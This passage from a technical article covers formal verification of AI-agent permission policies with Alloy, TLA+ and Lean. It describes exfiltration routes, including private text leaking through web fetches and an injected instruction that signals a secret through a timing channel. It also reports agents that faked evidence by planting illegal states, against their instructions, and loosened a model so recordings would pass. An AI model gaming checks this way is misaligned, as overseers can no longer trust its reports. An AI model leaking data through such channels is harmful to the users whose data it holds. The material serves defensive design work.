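| Search tree | 6 | 8,772 | 99.3% |
| Search tree | 7 | 41,300 | 99.3% |
| Disjoint sets | 4 | 18,280 | 95.1% |
| Disjoint sets | 5 | 1,246,380 | 95.1% |
| Fibonacci heap | 4 | 34,650 | 81.5% |
| Fibonacci heap | 5 | 941,058 | 88.9% |

At the largest scope tested, the inputs exposed more than 90% of the altered versions for eight of the ten structures. Some of the undetected versions behaved the same as the original program, so they contained no fault to find. This was true of every undetected Fibonacci heap version the researchers inspected. In the search tree, inputs of size five were enough to run every line of code, but catching every real fault took size six, so running every line does not show that the scope is large enough.

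Oetsch and colleagues repeated the experiment on 20 problems from a logic-programming competition. Small scopes again caught nearly all the detectable faults, but the detection rate often rose in jumps rather than steadily.

| Problem | Share of altered programs detected |
|---|---|
| Graph coloring | 22% at scope 2, 43% at 3, 95% at 4 |
| Solitaire | 0% at scope 2, 4% at 4, 96% at 6 |
| Knight's tour | 0% at scope 5, 77% at 6, 78% at 7 |
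| Labyrinth | 6% at scope 6, 7% at 7, 94% at 8 |

A search that finds no faults just below the jump gives almost no evidence that the program is correct. Someone who tested the labyrinth program at scopes six and seven, saw the rate level off and stopped there would have missed almost every fault. As a rule of thumb, Oetsch and colleagues suggest starting at a scope equal to the number of constants the program mentions plus the largest number of variables in any one rule. Every program needed a scope larger than that sum, but only by a few.

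Both studies made one small change to a correct program. In the logic programs, the change was sometimes to delete a whole rule, so the results cover simple omissions. But a permission scheme can also lack protection against something its designers never considered, such as redirects, and these experiments provide little evidence of how large a counterexample it takes to reveal such a flaw. The flaws in earlier sections don't help, because most were found by searches with small limits, which could not have found flaws that need large counterexamples.

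### Few objects, many steps

The experiments also measured size in objects, not steps, and a flaw that involves few objects can take many steps to appear. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes a flaw in the design of Amazon's DynamoDB database whose shortest error trace was 35 steps. According to the *Abridged Version of Amazon Paper*, the engineer responsible for the database's replication and fault tolerance had already tested the mechanisms extensively and written detailed informal proofs. Chord's failures similarly involved few members but took about 20 events.

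A search that stops after ten steps, as Alloy 6 does by default, would have missed the DynamoDB flaw. TLC could find the flaw because it limits the number of objects but keeps following steps until there are no new states. So the small scope hypothesis is better supported for the number of agents, files or lists than for the length of a trace.

### The office assistant's fifth step

The first repair of the office assistant denies `fetch_url` if the assistant has searched files in the same session. This repair passed `check NoLeak for 4 Step`, but Alloy finds a leak when the scope is raised to five.

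| Step | Action | Private text beforehand | Searched files this session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_files` | Nowhere | No |
| 2 | `save_note` | Context | Yes |
| 3 | New session | Context, notebook | Yes |
| 4 | `read_note` | Notebook | No |
| 5 | `fetch_url` | Context, notebook | No |

On Monday, an employee asks the assistant to summarize the pay review and save the summary as a note. On Tuesday, the employee asks it to read the note and look up what rivals pay. The enforcement point records only whether anyone has searched files in the current session, and the note itself has no label, so on Tuesday there is no record that its text came from a private file.

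The Alloy description contained everything needed to find this leak, but the scope was too small. A designer could have predicted the right scope by tracing how private text might outlast the enforcement point's memory. That takes five steps: the text has to enter the context, go into storage, survive whatever clears the memory, come back and then leave.

An engineer can also prove that a scope is large enough. Three yes-or-no values, with eight possible combinations, determine what can happen next: whether the context is private, whether the notebook is private, and whether the assistant has searched files this session. A shortest trace never repeats a combination, because cutting out the steps between the two visits would make it shorter. Any reachable combination is therefore at most seven steps from the start, so if a leaking call is possible, it can happen by the eighth step. For this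 description, a check with a scope of eight that finds no leak would rule out leaks in runs of any length.

In fact only five of the eight combinations are reachable, and the most distant takes four steps, so a scope of five is enough.

### Carrying the label into the note

To fix the leak, the enforcement point has to label the notebook as well as the session. In Alloy, this requires a second field, `marked`, which lists the places the enforcement point has recorded as private. The existing field `holds` lists the places where private text really is.

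```
sig Step { does: Action, holds, marked: set Place }

pred permitted [s: Step] {
  s.does = EmailOutsider implies s in Approved
  s.does = FetchUrl implies Context not in s.marked
}
```

A new fact, omitted here, makes `marked` start empty and change by the same rules as `holds`. The five-step leak disappears because `read_note` now marks Tuesday's context, so the policy denies the fetch.

The repair also blocks more work. All notes in the notebook share one mark, which is never removed, so once anything private is saved, reading any note blocks web access for the rest of that session, even if the note contains only train times. Marking each note separately would avoid this, but it would enlarge the search.

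### How fast the search grows

The assistant has eight possible actions at each step, which gives 4,096 sequences of four steps, 32,768 of five and more than a billion of ten. TLC avoids most of this growth by treating sequences that lead to the same state as one. However, the number of states can double with each added yes-or-no value. If 20 notes and the context can each be private or not, there are 2^21 combinations, or about two million.

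Adding objects often enlarges the search even more. For the disjoint sets that Marinov and colleagues tested, raising the scope from four to five multiplied the number of inputs by 68. In a scheduling problem from the competition, raising the scope from three to four increased the number of inputs from 3.9 million to at least 130 billion, and the time to test each altered program rose from 12 seconds to 194.

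The size of the space poorly predicts a solver's running time, though. For another of the competition problems, raising the scope from five to eight increased the number of inputs from about 11 million to at least 7 × 10^19, but the time per program only from 2.7 seconds to 4.7 seconds. An engineer can usually just raise the scope until the solver becomes too slow.

### Cutoffs

A cutoff is a size c such that any flaw in a system of any size also appears at size c. If somebody proves that c is a cutoff, a search up to c that finds no flaws shows that there are none at any size. Lowe proved a cutoff by hand for the repaired Needham-Schroeder protocol.

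The first repair of the office assistant has a cutoff of one note, because merging all the notes in a leaking run into one preserves the leak. Private text that came back into the context through one of the original notes still comes back through the merged note, and the policy still allows the fetch because it checks only file searches. A search with one note would therefore find a leak if any number of notes could cause one. This argument would fail for a policy that counts or compares notes, such as one that allows at most three private notes, so changing the rules can invalidate a cutoff.

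Acharya and Gupta state that, for MCP agents with finitely many trust domains and security levels, a program can decide whether data ever flows to a place whose security level is too low. This is weaker than a cutoff because a program could settle the question for one configuration at a time, but the result doesn't establish that a small configuration can represent a large one.

### An inductive invariant for the notebook

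An inductive invariant removes the limit on steps. For the repaired assistant, a suitable candidate is that every place holding private text is marked:

```
pred covered [s: Step] { s.holds in s.marked }

assert Preserved {
  all s: Step, t: s.next | covered[s] implies covered[t]
}
check Preserved for 2 Step
```

For this check, the engineer removes the lines that make the first step start empty, so that the two steps can be any consecutive pair in a run. Alloy finds no counterexample. The condition also holds at the start, when nothing is private, and it implies `NoLeak` because the policy allows a fetch only from an unmarked context, and an unmarked context holds no private text. These three facts rule out the leak in runs of every length.

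A weaker candidate requires only that the context be marked if it holds private text. It fails the check because Alloy can start from an unmarked notebook that holds private text, and `read_note` then brings that text into an unmarked context. That read is the fourth step of the five-step leak. An engineer who had tried to prove the first repair this way would have found the problem with a scope of two. Unlike the unreachable state in the email cap example, this starting state can occur under the first repair, since three ordinary steps lead to it.

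The invariant also holds for any number of separately marked notes. Each action reads or writes at most one note, so if the check failed with many notes, it would also fail with one.

### Proof for a whole policy

A coding agent can create any number of files and copy data among them, and its policy may have dozens of rules. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy language for such agents inside the proof assistant Lean. A Tether policy refers to 11 kinds of action, including reading, writing, copying and uploading a file. The formal model keeps a label for each file and for the agent's context, as well as the agent's privilege level. The labels have four levels of confidentiality, from public to secret, and two of integrity.

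Each action changes the labels in a fixed way. Reading a file raises the context's label to cover the file's, and writing from the context raises the file's label to cover the context's. Copying a file gives the destination the source's label and leaves the context's label unchanged. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it and tries to upload it again. The two upload commands are identical, but the policy allows the first and denies the second because the report's label has changed.

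If labels don't travel with the data, a policy can only catch chains of copies up to a fixed length. Dogwood's rules search a log of past calls, so a rule that looks for one copy between the confidential file and the upload misses a chain of two. Sistla and colleagues calculate that with m kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to k copies takes m + m² + … + m^k patterns. With three kinds of action, covering chains of up to four copies would take 120 patterns, and a chain of five would still get through.

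To verify a policy, an engineer specifies the starting state (or a condition on it) and a bad state. The goal is to prove that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, reaches the bad state. A language model then writes either a proof by induction or a trace that ends in the bad state, and Lean checks it. A mistake by the language model can therefore waste time but cannot make a false claim pass. If the model finds neither, it remains unknown whether the bad state can be reached.

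Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants for a policy of 24 rules. Several of them depend on labels staying correct over long runs:

- Secret data never enters the agent's context if the run starts without any there.
- Secret data never leaves the local network, and sensitive data reaches only local hosts and the application's own services.
- The agent can't gain administrator rights after seeing sensitive, secret or untrusted data.

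Other invariants, such as the one that no data goes to a host on the blocklist, nearly restate a single rule. The two invariants about where data goes are more demanding because their definitions of "enters" and "reaches" follow the data itself rather than its label. Proving them requires showing that labels always stay up to date with the data, which is the same idea as `covered`.

The proof also remains valid when a rule is added to the policy. Any matching rule that denies an action overrides the others, and this policy allows whatever no rule matches, so a new rule can only remove permissions. Editing or deleting a rule requires a new proof. The office assistant doesn't need a proof, since a short search already settles the question. Proof is worth the effort when the number of files or agents has no natural limit and nobody has found a cutoff.

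### A leak that no single run shows

All the methods so far examine one run at a time and check whether private text ends up where it shouldn't. Checking a stricter requirement, noninterference, involves comparing two runs. If the employee's requests and everything outsiders supply are the same in both runs, outsiders must observe the same thing in both, even if the private files differ.

The office assistant with a marked notebook fails this test. Suppose an attacker injects an instruction for it to save a note only if a confidential plan mentions a merger. The next day, the employee asks the assistant to check the notebook and then open a certain public page.

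| Step | The plan mentions a merger | The plan mentions no merger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_files` | `search_files` |
| 2 | `save_note` marks the notebook | `read_inbox` |
| 3 | New session | New session |
| 4 | `read_note` marks the context | `read_note` returns nothing private |
| 5 | The policy denies `fetch_url` | The policy allows `fetch_url` |

The address in step 5 is the same in both runs and contains no private text, so `NoLeak` holds in each. But whoever runs the page can tell whether there will be a merger by seeing whether a request arrives. The repair created this channel, because the presence of a mark now depends on what the private file contains.

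A program that monitors the agent can observe only the run that happens, so, as Sistla and colleagues acknowledge, Tether cannot precisely guarantee noninterference. At design time, an engineer can run two copies of the assistant side by side in one formal model, a technique known as self-composition. The property then becomes an ordinary invariant of the pair, which requires that any fetch that goes through in one copy also goes through in the other.

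If the language model could choose any call in either copy, it could fetch a page in one and not in the other for no reason, and the check would always fail. The engineer therefore requires both copies to make the same call while neither context is marked, and lets the calls differ once either context is marked. New sessions start in both copies at once, because the employee starts them. Under these conditions, the search finds the pair of runs in the table.

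Pairing can square the number of states. The office assistant had five states under its first repair, so a pair has at most 25, which is easy to check. The largest protocol that Xia and colleagues checked had 7.7 million states, so a pair could have up to 59 trillion. In Alloy, pairing doubles the number of variables. The engineer also has to specify exactly what outsiders can observe and make an exception for emails that a person approved, because those are supposed to reveal something.

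The policy could close the channel by marking the notebook as soon as the context becomes private, whether or not the assistant saves anything. Both copies then reach step 4 with a marked notebook, and the policy denies both fetches. The invariant `covered` still holds, since it allows extra marks. But after one file search, the assistant could never again use the web in a session where it reads a note.

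A team might reasonably accept the leak, depending on how much information it can reveal. With a single mark that never clears, an attacker can learn only when the notebook first became private. Separate marks for each note, which looked more convenient, could reveal one yes-or-no answer per note, so twenty notes would be enough to transmit any salary up to a million.

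## Whether the formal model matches the deployed system

Every search for leaks in the office assistant depends on one line of Alloy, which lists the tools that can send text out of the company. In `NoLeak`, these are `FetchUrl` and `EmailOutsider`. Suppose the designer had left out `FetchUrl` because fetching a page looks like reading. Even an honest server might mark the tool read-only, since it changes nothing. Without `FetchUrl`, the property would require approval only for email to outsiders, which the policy already requires. Alloy would find no counterexample at any scope, even though the assistant could still leak salary data by putting it in web addresses.

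A formal model can be wrong in two directions. If the deployed system can do something the formal model can't, a search may miss a real flaw, as it does here. If the formal model can do something the system can't, the search may raise a false alarm, which wastes time but hides nothing. Let D be the runs of the deployed system, simplified to the terms of the formal model, and let M be the runs the formal model allows. A clean result carries over to the system if

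D ⊆ M

A run includes where the text ends up. The real assistant has a run in which a fetch sends private text to a stranger's server. The mistaken formal model has no such run, so the condition fails.

### How the two come apart

For agents, most mismatches come from the tools and from changes after the check:

- Some tools have effects that nobody wrote down. `fetch_url` is one example, and a file search that sends each query to an outside service would be another.
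- The text of a shell command often doesn't determine what the command does. `make test` runs whatever the project's Makefile lists under that name, and a coding agent can usually edit the Makefile. Tether, the policy language in the previous section, has to infer a command's effects before its rules can apply.
- A server can change a tool after a team has approved it. The client can store a fingerprint of the definition and stop when it changes, but this doesn't detect new code behind an unchanged definition on somebody else's machine.
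- Developers edit the enforcement code and forget the formal model. OpenClaw warns that its own code may diverge from its formal models in this way.

Sometimes a team can make an assumption true by enforcing it. If the formal model treats `save_note` as unable to reach the network, the team can run that tool in a sandbox without network access. For shell commands, the formal model can treat every command as able to do anything the sandbox permits. This produces false alarms but misses no violations, provided the sandbox works. For assumptions it doesn't enforce, the team has to compare the formal model with the running software.

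### Replaying a counterexample

A counterexample is a run in M that breaks the property, and replaying it tests whether the real system can do the same thing. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, automated this step. Their system, also called Specula, uses coding agents to write TLA+ descriptions of existing programs, and they applied it to 36 distributed systems and 12 concurrent ones. When TLC finds a counterexample, an agent writes a test that forces the program through the same order of events. It tries four methods and stops at the first that works:

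1. Call the program through its public interface.
2. Add delays between those calls.
3. Set up a starting condition, such as a value left behind by a crash.
4. Add delays inside the program's own code.

The agent may not plant an illegal state, call private functions or change the program's logic, because any of these could cause a failure that no user could trigger. In libgomp, a library that GCC uses to run code in parallel, one well-placed delay reliably reproduced a deadlock that had been in the code for at least five years.

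Of the counterexamples that reached this stage, 47.5% were real bugs. In another 48.8%, the agents found evidence that the formal model or the property was wrong and used it to make repairs. A counterexample was about as likely to come from an error in the model or property as from a real bug, so there is reason for caution about traces nobody has replayed, including those Zheng and Zhang were still testing. Replay also can't expose the `fetch_url` mistake, because that search produces no counterexample to replay.

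### Checking recorded runs

Trace validation takes a run of the real system and tests whether the formal model allows it. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024) describes a method in which engineers add logging to the program, run it, and collect the events in one file. The model checker TLC then tries to match each event in order to a step that the specification permits. If no permitted step fits the next event, the program and the specification disagree at that point.

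The office assistant's email cap shows what this can catch. In the repaired design, the enforcement point increases its counter when it checks a call. Suppose the deployed code still does so when it sends the email. A test with a single email works normally and produces this log:

| Event | Counter afterwards, in the log | Counter afterwards, in the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Check call 1 | 0 | 1 |
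| Send email 1 | 1 | 1 |

TLC can't match the first event, so the team learns that the repair never reached the code, even though nothing went wrong in the test. If the log had recorded only event names, the run would have passed, because both versions check a call and then send it.

Trace validation therefore catches only differences that appear in the log. A log of tool names and decisions would be consistent with the mistaken description of `fetch_url`. To find the mistake, the team would have to record what leaves the company's network during a test and compare it with what the formal model allows.

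The recorded runs also have to exercise the relevant code. An article for SIGOPS, the ACM's operating systems group, describes a variant that splits each recording into single steps and reports a pass rate for each kind of step. In one test of a lock in the Asterinas operating system, one kind of step had no pass rate because the program had never performed it. Recordings can establish that D ⊆ M only if they cover every possible run.

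Whoever repairs a formal model may also be tempted to loosen it until the recordings pass. Cheng and colleagues found an agent doing this with a model of Kudu, a storage system that keeps copies of a log on several machines. To fit a recording, the agent let a machine overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived, although the real code does so only if the entries conflict. The loosened model passed trace validation, but it allowed a delayed message to erase entries that the machines had already agreed on. Specula therefore also checks each repaired model against basic invariants of the protocol, which exposed the error.

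### Random testing against an executable specification

A policy engine is easier to compare with its specification than a whole agent, because it is a function that returns a decision for each request. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe how Amazon's developers do this for the Cedar language. They wrote the parts that evaluate and validate policies twice, once in Rust for the product and once in Lean as a specification that can run. The Lean version has 1,673 lines, compared with 11,579 for the same parts in Rust. The developers prove properties of the Lean version, such as that a matching `forbid` rule always wins, and then test whether the Rust version agrees with it:

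1. A generator invents a schema, data that fits the schema, and a policy and request that refer to the data. If it chose each of these independently, most policies would mention things that don't exist and would test little except error handling.
2. Both versions process the same input.
3. If their answers differ, a developer works out which version is wrong.

Each test runs for six hours a day, and most cover millions of inputs. Some components, such as the parser, have no Lean version, so the developers test properties of their Rust code directly. Random testing found 21 bugs in total.

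| Test | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rust and Lean make the same decisions | 6 | Rust accepted network addresses with octal numbers and Lean did not |
| Rust and Lean accept the same policies as valid | 4 | Rust rejected some policies it should have accepted |
| Printing a policy and parsing it again changes nothing | 6 | The parser misread some text patterns |
| Formatting a policy changes nothing | 2 | The formatter dropped comments |
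| Valid policies never cause type errors | 3 | The validator ignored some namespaces |

The error was sometimes in the Lean version, which wrongly rejected `::`, a valid network address. Work on the Lean version and its proofs exposed four more bugs, including one that could make the validator run forever. Random testing had missed that bug because the inputs that trigger it are so rare.

Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that random testing missed. In three cases the generator never produced an input that triggered the bug, in three it didn't produce malformed input, and in three no test covered the relevant interface. One bug is worrying for access control because the Rust code incorrectly implemented `in`, which determines, for example, whether a user belongs to a group.

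The office assistant's decision logic is small enough to test exhaustively. Eight actions, two places that may each be marked, and an approval that may be present give 8 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 cases. A test could run all 64 through the enforcement point and compare the decisions and updated marks with the Alloy rules. Random text would still be useful for testing the code that decides whether an address belongs to an outsider.

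### A test that preserves a mismatch

Tenuo, which implements delegation tokens of the kind Niyikiza proposed, has a smaller set of tests that compare its Rust code with results from Alloy and Z3. In one test the Rust code and Alloy give different results, although according to a comment at the top of the file, the tests ensure that the Rust code is "a perfect reflection of the math". In that test, a parent token accepts either of two values, and its child accepts only one of them. This is a valid narrowing in Alloy, but the Rust code rejects it, and the test passes only if it does.

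This mismatch is safe, since refusing a valid delegation is inconvenient but gives nobody extra access. However, the test would now fail if a developer changed the Rust code to match the Alloy description.

The random tests in the same file vary in strength. For numerical ranges, the test checks that the code accepts a child value inside the parent's range and rejects one outside it. For network addresses, it checks only that the code accepts children narrower than the parent, so a program that accepted every child network, including wider ones, would pass. Tenuo may check this elsewhere, but a conformance test for attenuation should always include attempts to widen a permission, because wrongly accepting one is the dangerous error.

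### Generating the constraints from the checked design

A team can also check a design first and then generate the system's constraints from it, which leaves less to compare afterwards. TraceFix, from Xia and colleagues, does this for groups of agents that share resources. A language model lists the agents, locks and message channels for a task, then writes a procedure for each agent. TLC searches the result for faults, and the language model uses each error trace to repair them. Each agent then gets its checked procedure in its prompt, and a monitor blocks any message or lock request that isn't on the list.

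Of the 48 protocols, 30 passed on the first attempt, and none needed more than four repairs. Most repairs fixed deadlocks. In one protocol, a reviewing agent stopped after three approvals, so a developer agent whose work failed a later test waited forever for another review. The repair kept the reviewer running until every developer had reported finishing.

The researchers then ran agents based on GPT-5 mini under four arrangements, with 432 runs each. A run counted as stuck if it ended in deadlock or in activity without progress.

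| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Stuck runs |
|---|---|---|
| Checked procedures in prompts, with the monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Checked procedures in prompts, without the monitor | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator that handles all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| A shared chat room with no protocol | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator followed the checked design most closely and had the fewest stuck runs, but it finished far fewer tasks than the monitor because it couldn't adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. A closer match between design and deployment can therefore make the agent less useful if the design leaves out ordinary failures.

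Xia and colleagues measured TLC's effect by running 15 tasks with protocols that had passed TLC and with protocols that had not, using the same monitor. The share of runs that got stuck was 31.1% with the protocols that had not passed and 14.1% with those that had. The benefit was less consistent for tasks where TLC had run out of time, because simplifying a protocol so that TLC could finish its search sometimes removed behavior the task needed.

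### Language models as authors

TraceFix relies on a language model to write TLA+, as many engineers now do. In the SysMoBench benchmark, a language model receives the source code of 11 systems and writes a TLA+ description of each. The benchmark scores whether each description compiles, runs in TLC, agrees with recorded runs of the system, and satisfies known invariants. According to the Specula team's SIGOPS article, leading language models in May 2026 had nearly perfect scores for syntax, but averaged about 46% for agreement with recordings and 41% for invariants.

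The team attributes the gap to what it calls textbook modeling, in which the language model reproduces a standard version of a protocol instead of describing the code. Claude Sonnet's description of leader election in ZooKeeper, a coordination service, kept a server's old vote when a new one arrived. ZooKeeper replaces the old vote, so Sonnet's version could reach states that ZooKeeper can't. Sonnet's version also refused messages from later election rounds, which ZooKeeper accepts after updating its own round number. It therefore left out states that ZooKeeper enters in every election, and a search would have missed any flaw in them.

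Later results are much better when the language model has to test its own drafts. Cheng and colleagues used the same scoring in July on five other systems, including MongoDB.

| Author of the TLA+ | TLC can run it | Agrees with recorded runs | Satisfies invariants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 70% | 84% |
| Opus 4.8 with standard TLA+ tools | 82% | 75% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 in Specula | 100% | 100% | 100% |
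| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Specula | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Specula | 56% | 51% | 17% |

Trace validation and repeated repair made a large difference, while standard tools for checking TLA+ made almost none. The perfect scores are slightly less impressive than they look, because Specula revises its drafts until they pass tests of the same kind. The bugs it found are stronger evidence. On the five systems, Specula found 62 bugs, while Opus 4.8 found two on its own and three with the standard tools. Across all 48 systems, Specula found 249 bugs, and by July developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 reported to them.

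Weaker language models still write formal specifications poorly. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 30 language models, some of them small, on writing specifications from plain English descriptions. Only 26.6% of the specifications passed the parser, and 8.6% passed the TLC model checker. Weaker models may also fake evidence that a bug is real. When Specula used Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached the replay stage. In six cases the agent made the replay succeed by planting an illegal state, which its instructions prohibited. With Opus 4.8, the agent never did this.

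The source a model is written from can also affect whether it exposes a bug. Rashid and Malik (2026), in *LLM2Alloy*, asked GPT-4o to describe Flipper, a library that turns software features on and off, once from its documentation and once from its code. The documentation requires every feature to have a unique name, but the code never checks this. GPT-4o wrote uniqueness as a condition to test when it worked from the documentation, and the tests generated from it exposed the bug. When it worked from the code, it wrote uniqueness as a `fact`, which excluded duplicate names from every case and hid the bug.

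The study was small and used an old language model, but the mistake would be serious in a permission scheme. For example, a `fact` that tool names are unique would hide every flaw that arises when two servers both offer `search_files`.

### Cheap to write, slower to review

Writing a formal model has become cheap. The Specula team had previously spent months writing TLA+ by hand for a single system. A full Specula run, including the search and the replays, costs a median of $57 and takes a median of 3.7 hours. *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (Erdem, 2026) describes a smaller example, in which a tool built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 received some code and recordings that involved etcd, a widely used data store. For about thirty cents, the tool wrote a specification and an invariant, and TLC found a violation that matched an open bug report. Erdem notes that this is a single case and that a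 careful person could have spotted the problem in the recording.

Making formal models easier to write also produces models that nobody has examined. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, from March 2026, Wayne reviewed a project whose Alloy file didn't compile, so its owner had evidently never run it. The file's assertions restated the definition they were supposed to test, as `NoLeak` does without `FetchUrl`. Wayne found this problem in almost every AI-written specification he saw, though he said the criticism might soon be out of date. The invariants that Specula wrote a few months later exposed deep bugs, so the criticism now applies mainly to people who ask for a specification and accept the first draft.

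Specula had to repair its first draft of the formal model for all 48 systems and its first draft of the invariants for 36. It could do this automatically because it had real code to run. A team designing a permission scheme before any code exists has no recorded runs to check its drafts against, so people have to review them.

*Alloy caught what we missed!*, a 2026 forum post, describes one such review. The project's design required a signed statement each time an administrator granted or revoked a permission. After several days of manual review, the author had an AI draft an Alloy version of the design, and Alloy found that one statement could justify both a grant and a revocation. The author, who is "not an Alloy hand", compared each result with the written design.

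Experienced Alloy users on the forum then questioned a `fact` that repeated a constraint already in a declaration. The author had kept it to catch mistakes in later edits, but if somebody loosened the declaration, the `fact` would silently reimpose the old limit and hide the change. The author replaced it with an assertion, which fails visibly. Comparing Alloy's results with the design would not have revealed this problem, because the results were correct at the time.

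In *A field report of using Alloy with agent-based development*, an engineer describes similar benefits and costs at a company that uses this approach at scale. The teams' agents write all the specifications, including the Alloy parts. Adding Alloy revealed defects in the specifications but did not measurably improve the code that agents generated from them. When a reader worried that the formal models would drift from the code, the engineer replied that every change starts with the specification and updates both, and that differential tests keep them aligned. The engineer also acknowledged "review fatigue", and the teams now concentrate human attention on the most critical parts. The post gives no figures for defects or review time.

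The effort of review depends on what the search returns. When Specula found two bugs in libgomp, people could confirm them in 1.5 hours because each came with a trace and a test that reproduced it. A clean result comes with no such evidence, so the reviewer has to look for behavior that is missing from the formal model, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a bug can go undetected in such a gap. For the office assistant, the reviewer has to check what enforces each `fact` in the deployed system and where each tool's arguments go. A language model can write the page of Alloy in moments and suggest answers to these questions, but somebody still has to confirm those answers against the tools themselves.

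## Where the properties and labels come from

The office assistant's `NoLeak` property covers only text that leaves the company. The assistant could email the whole pay review to every colleague, and no search would report a problem, because nobody has written a property about what colleagues may read. Comparing the formal model with the tools would not reveal this gap either. Somebody has to work out what could go wrong and write a property for it before a search can find it.

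### From losses to requirements

For their calendar agent, Doshi and colleagues used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and autonomous vehicles. It looks for harm that comes from how the parts of a system interact, even when no single part fails. Adapted to agents, it has five steps:

1. List everyone the agent affects, directly (the user) or indirectly (other people at the user's meetings).
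2. List what each of them values. The user values privacy, and the others value hearing about changes in time.
3. Turn each value into a loss, such as a leak of private information or a late notice.
4. Find behavior that could cause each loss, such as an email that includes private details.
5. Decide which losses matter enough to address, and write a requirement for each.

This gave two requirements. First, notification emails may include only the event's essential details (time, location, title and description), and no private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user explicitly authorizes it. Second, the agent must promptly notify all other attendees whenever it updates an event.

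For the office assistant, the first step would add the colleagues whose salaries appear in the files. They presumably don't want their coworkers to know what they earn, which leads to the requirement missing from `NoLeak`. The fourth step also makes `fetch_url` harder to overlook, because it involves looking for ways salary data could reach somebody rather than tools that write data.

The method can produce more requirements than people can review. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) ran an automated version with GPT-5 on a medical-records assistant and got 5,138 candidate requirements. They reduced these to 38 by sampling at random, merging similar entries and removing duplicates. That was reasonable for a study, but a hospital couldn't discard requirements at random, so somebody would have to decide which ones matter.

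### What a label rule leaves out

A solver can't test whether a detail is "private" or "essential", so Doshi and colleagues replaced the requirements with the two rules described in the section on data flows. One keeps event details, and anything derived from them, out of emails to people who aren't attending. The other requires an email to each attendee right after every update.

Suppose the user moves a meeting with Bob to 3 PM because of a medical appointment. The requirements and the rules then conflict on several possible emails to Bob.

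| Email to Bob | Requirements | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the title of the medical appointment | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Mentions the treatment, which the user described only in the chat | Forbidden | Allowed, unless chat text has a label too |
| Gives the new time and no reason | Required | Forbidden if read strictly, because the new time derives from the private appointment |
| Gives the new time as 4 PM | Doesn't notify Bob of the actual change | Allowed, and counts as the required notice |

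Developers can fix each of these cases, for example by labeling chat text or by allowing the new time as an exception. But they have to think of the case first, because a search that uses only the rules will not find it.

### Specifications that pass without testing anything

A property can also pass because of a mistake in the formal model. The office assistant's Alloy description includes the line `no first.holds`, which means that the context contains no private text at the start. If the engineer writes `no Step.holds` instead, the context never contains private text, so `NoLeak` holds at every scope even if the policy allows everything.

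The slip conflicts with the rule that a file search makes the context private, so Alloy discards every trace with a search before the last step. Other traces remain, such as one that reads the inbox four times, so the most basic test, an empty `run {}` command that searches for any instance, would succeed. If another fact required an early file search, no trace would satisfy the description and every assertion would pass, but `run {}` would expose the contradiction by returning nothing.

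*Enhancing the Alloy Analyzer with Patterns of Analysis* gives an example of a partial contradiction. A declaration requires every employee to have a project, while another constraint requires employees in a pool to have none. Pool employees therefore can't exist, so any claim about them passes.

Searching for a useful trace catches these partial contradictions. The command `run Useful`, from the section on data flows, searches for a trace in which an email is sent from a private context, so it finds none when the description contains `no Step.holds`. If it finds a trace, private text can exist in the formal model.

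TLA+ descriptions can fail the same way. In the approval example, if the engineer misspells the precondition of `Revoke` as `approval = "Live"`, nobody can withdraw an approval. TLC then finds four states instead of eight, and `NeverUnapproved` holds in all of them although the design is faulty. TLC has no `run` command, but the engineer can give it an invariant that ought to fail, such as `approval # "revoked"`. If TLC finds no violation, revocation never happens in the formal model. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* explains why such tests are worth running after a check succeeds. Most model checkers provide no evidence for a positive answer, which may come from an error in the formal model or the property.

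Another routine check is to break the design on purpose, as OpenClaw's developers did with their faulty variants. If the engineer deletes the office assistant's whole policy, `NoLeak` should fail. But a single broken version doesn't reveal a missing sink. If `NoLeak` omits `FetchUrl`, deleting the policy still produces a leak through `EmailOutsider`, so `NoLeak` still fails as expected and appears to be correct.

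The engineer should therefore delete the policy and, for each tool, have Alloy search for a leak that ends in that tool, then for a leak in which that tool is the only source of private text. If Alloy finds no leak in one of these searches, somebody who knows the tool should explain why. Alloy finds none with `read_inbox` as the only source, and there is no good explanation for that, because the payroll department may send payslips by email. The description treats mail as untrusted but not private, so even the repaired assistant could put a payslip in a web address without violating `NoLeak`.

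### Mistakes people make in Alloy

The best data on these errors comes from Alloy4Fun, a website where students translate English requirements into Alloy and check their translations against a hidden correct answer. In *Right or Wrong*, Jovanovic and Sullivan (2024) studied 97,755 submissions to the site, removing empty and unusable entries and sorting the rest.

| Submission | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct | 25.4% |
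| Allows cases it should exclude | 13.4% |
| Excludes cases it should allow | 8.7% |
| Both | 23.3% |
| Does not compile | 29.3% |

These are single submissions, and students could keep trying until they found a correct answer, which they did in 67% of attempts at an exercise. But 45% of all submissions compiled and had the wrong meaning, and an engineer with a real permission scheme has no hidden answer to check against for such errors.

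A common mistake was to write `in`, which means "is a subset of", where the requirement needed an overlap. Suppose the office assistant must not send confidential attachments, and the engineer writes the rule like this:

```
m.attachments in Confidential implies m in Denied
```

The rule denies a message only if *all* its attachments are confidential, so adding a lunch menu to a salary file allows the message. It also denies every message without attachments, because the empty set is a subset of any set. The correct condition is `some m.attachments & Confidential`. Some students also left out `always`, so a requirement meant to hold at every moment applied only to the first.

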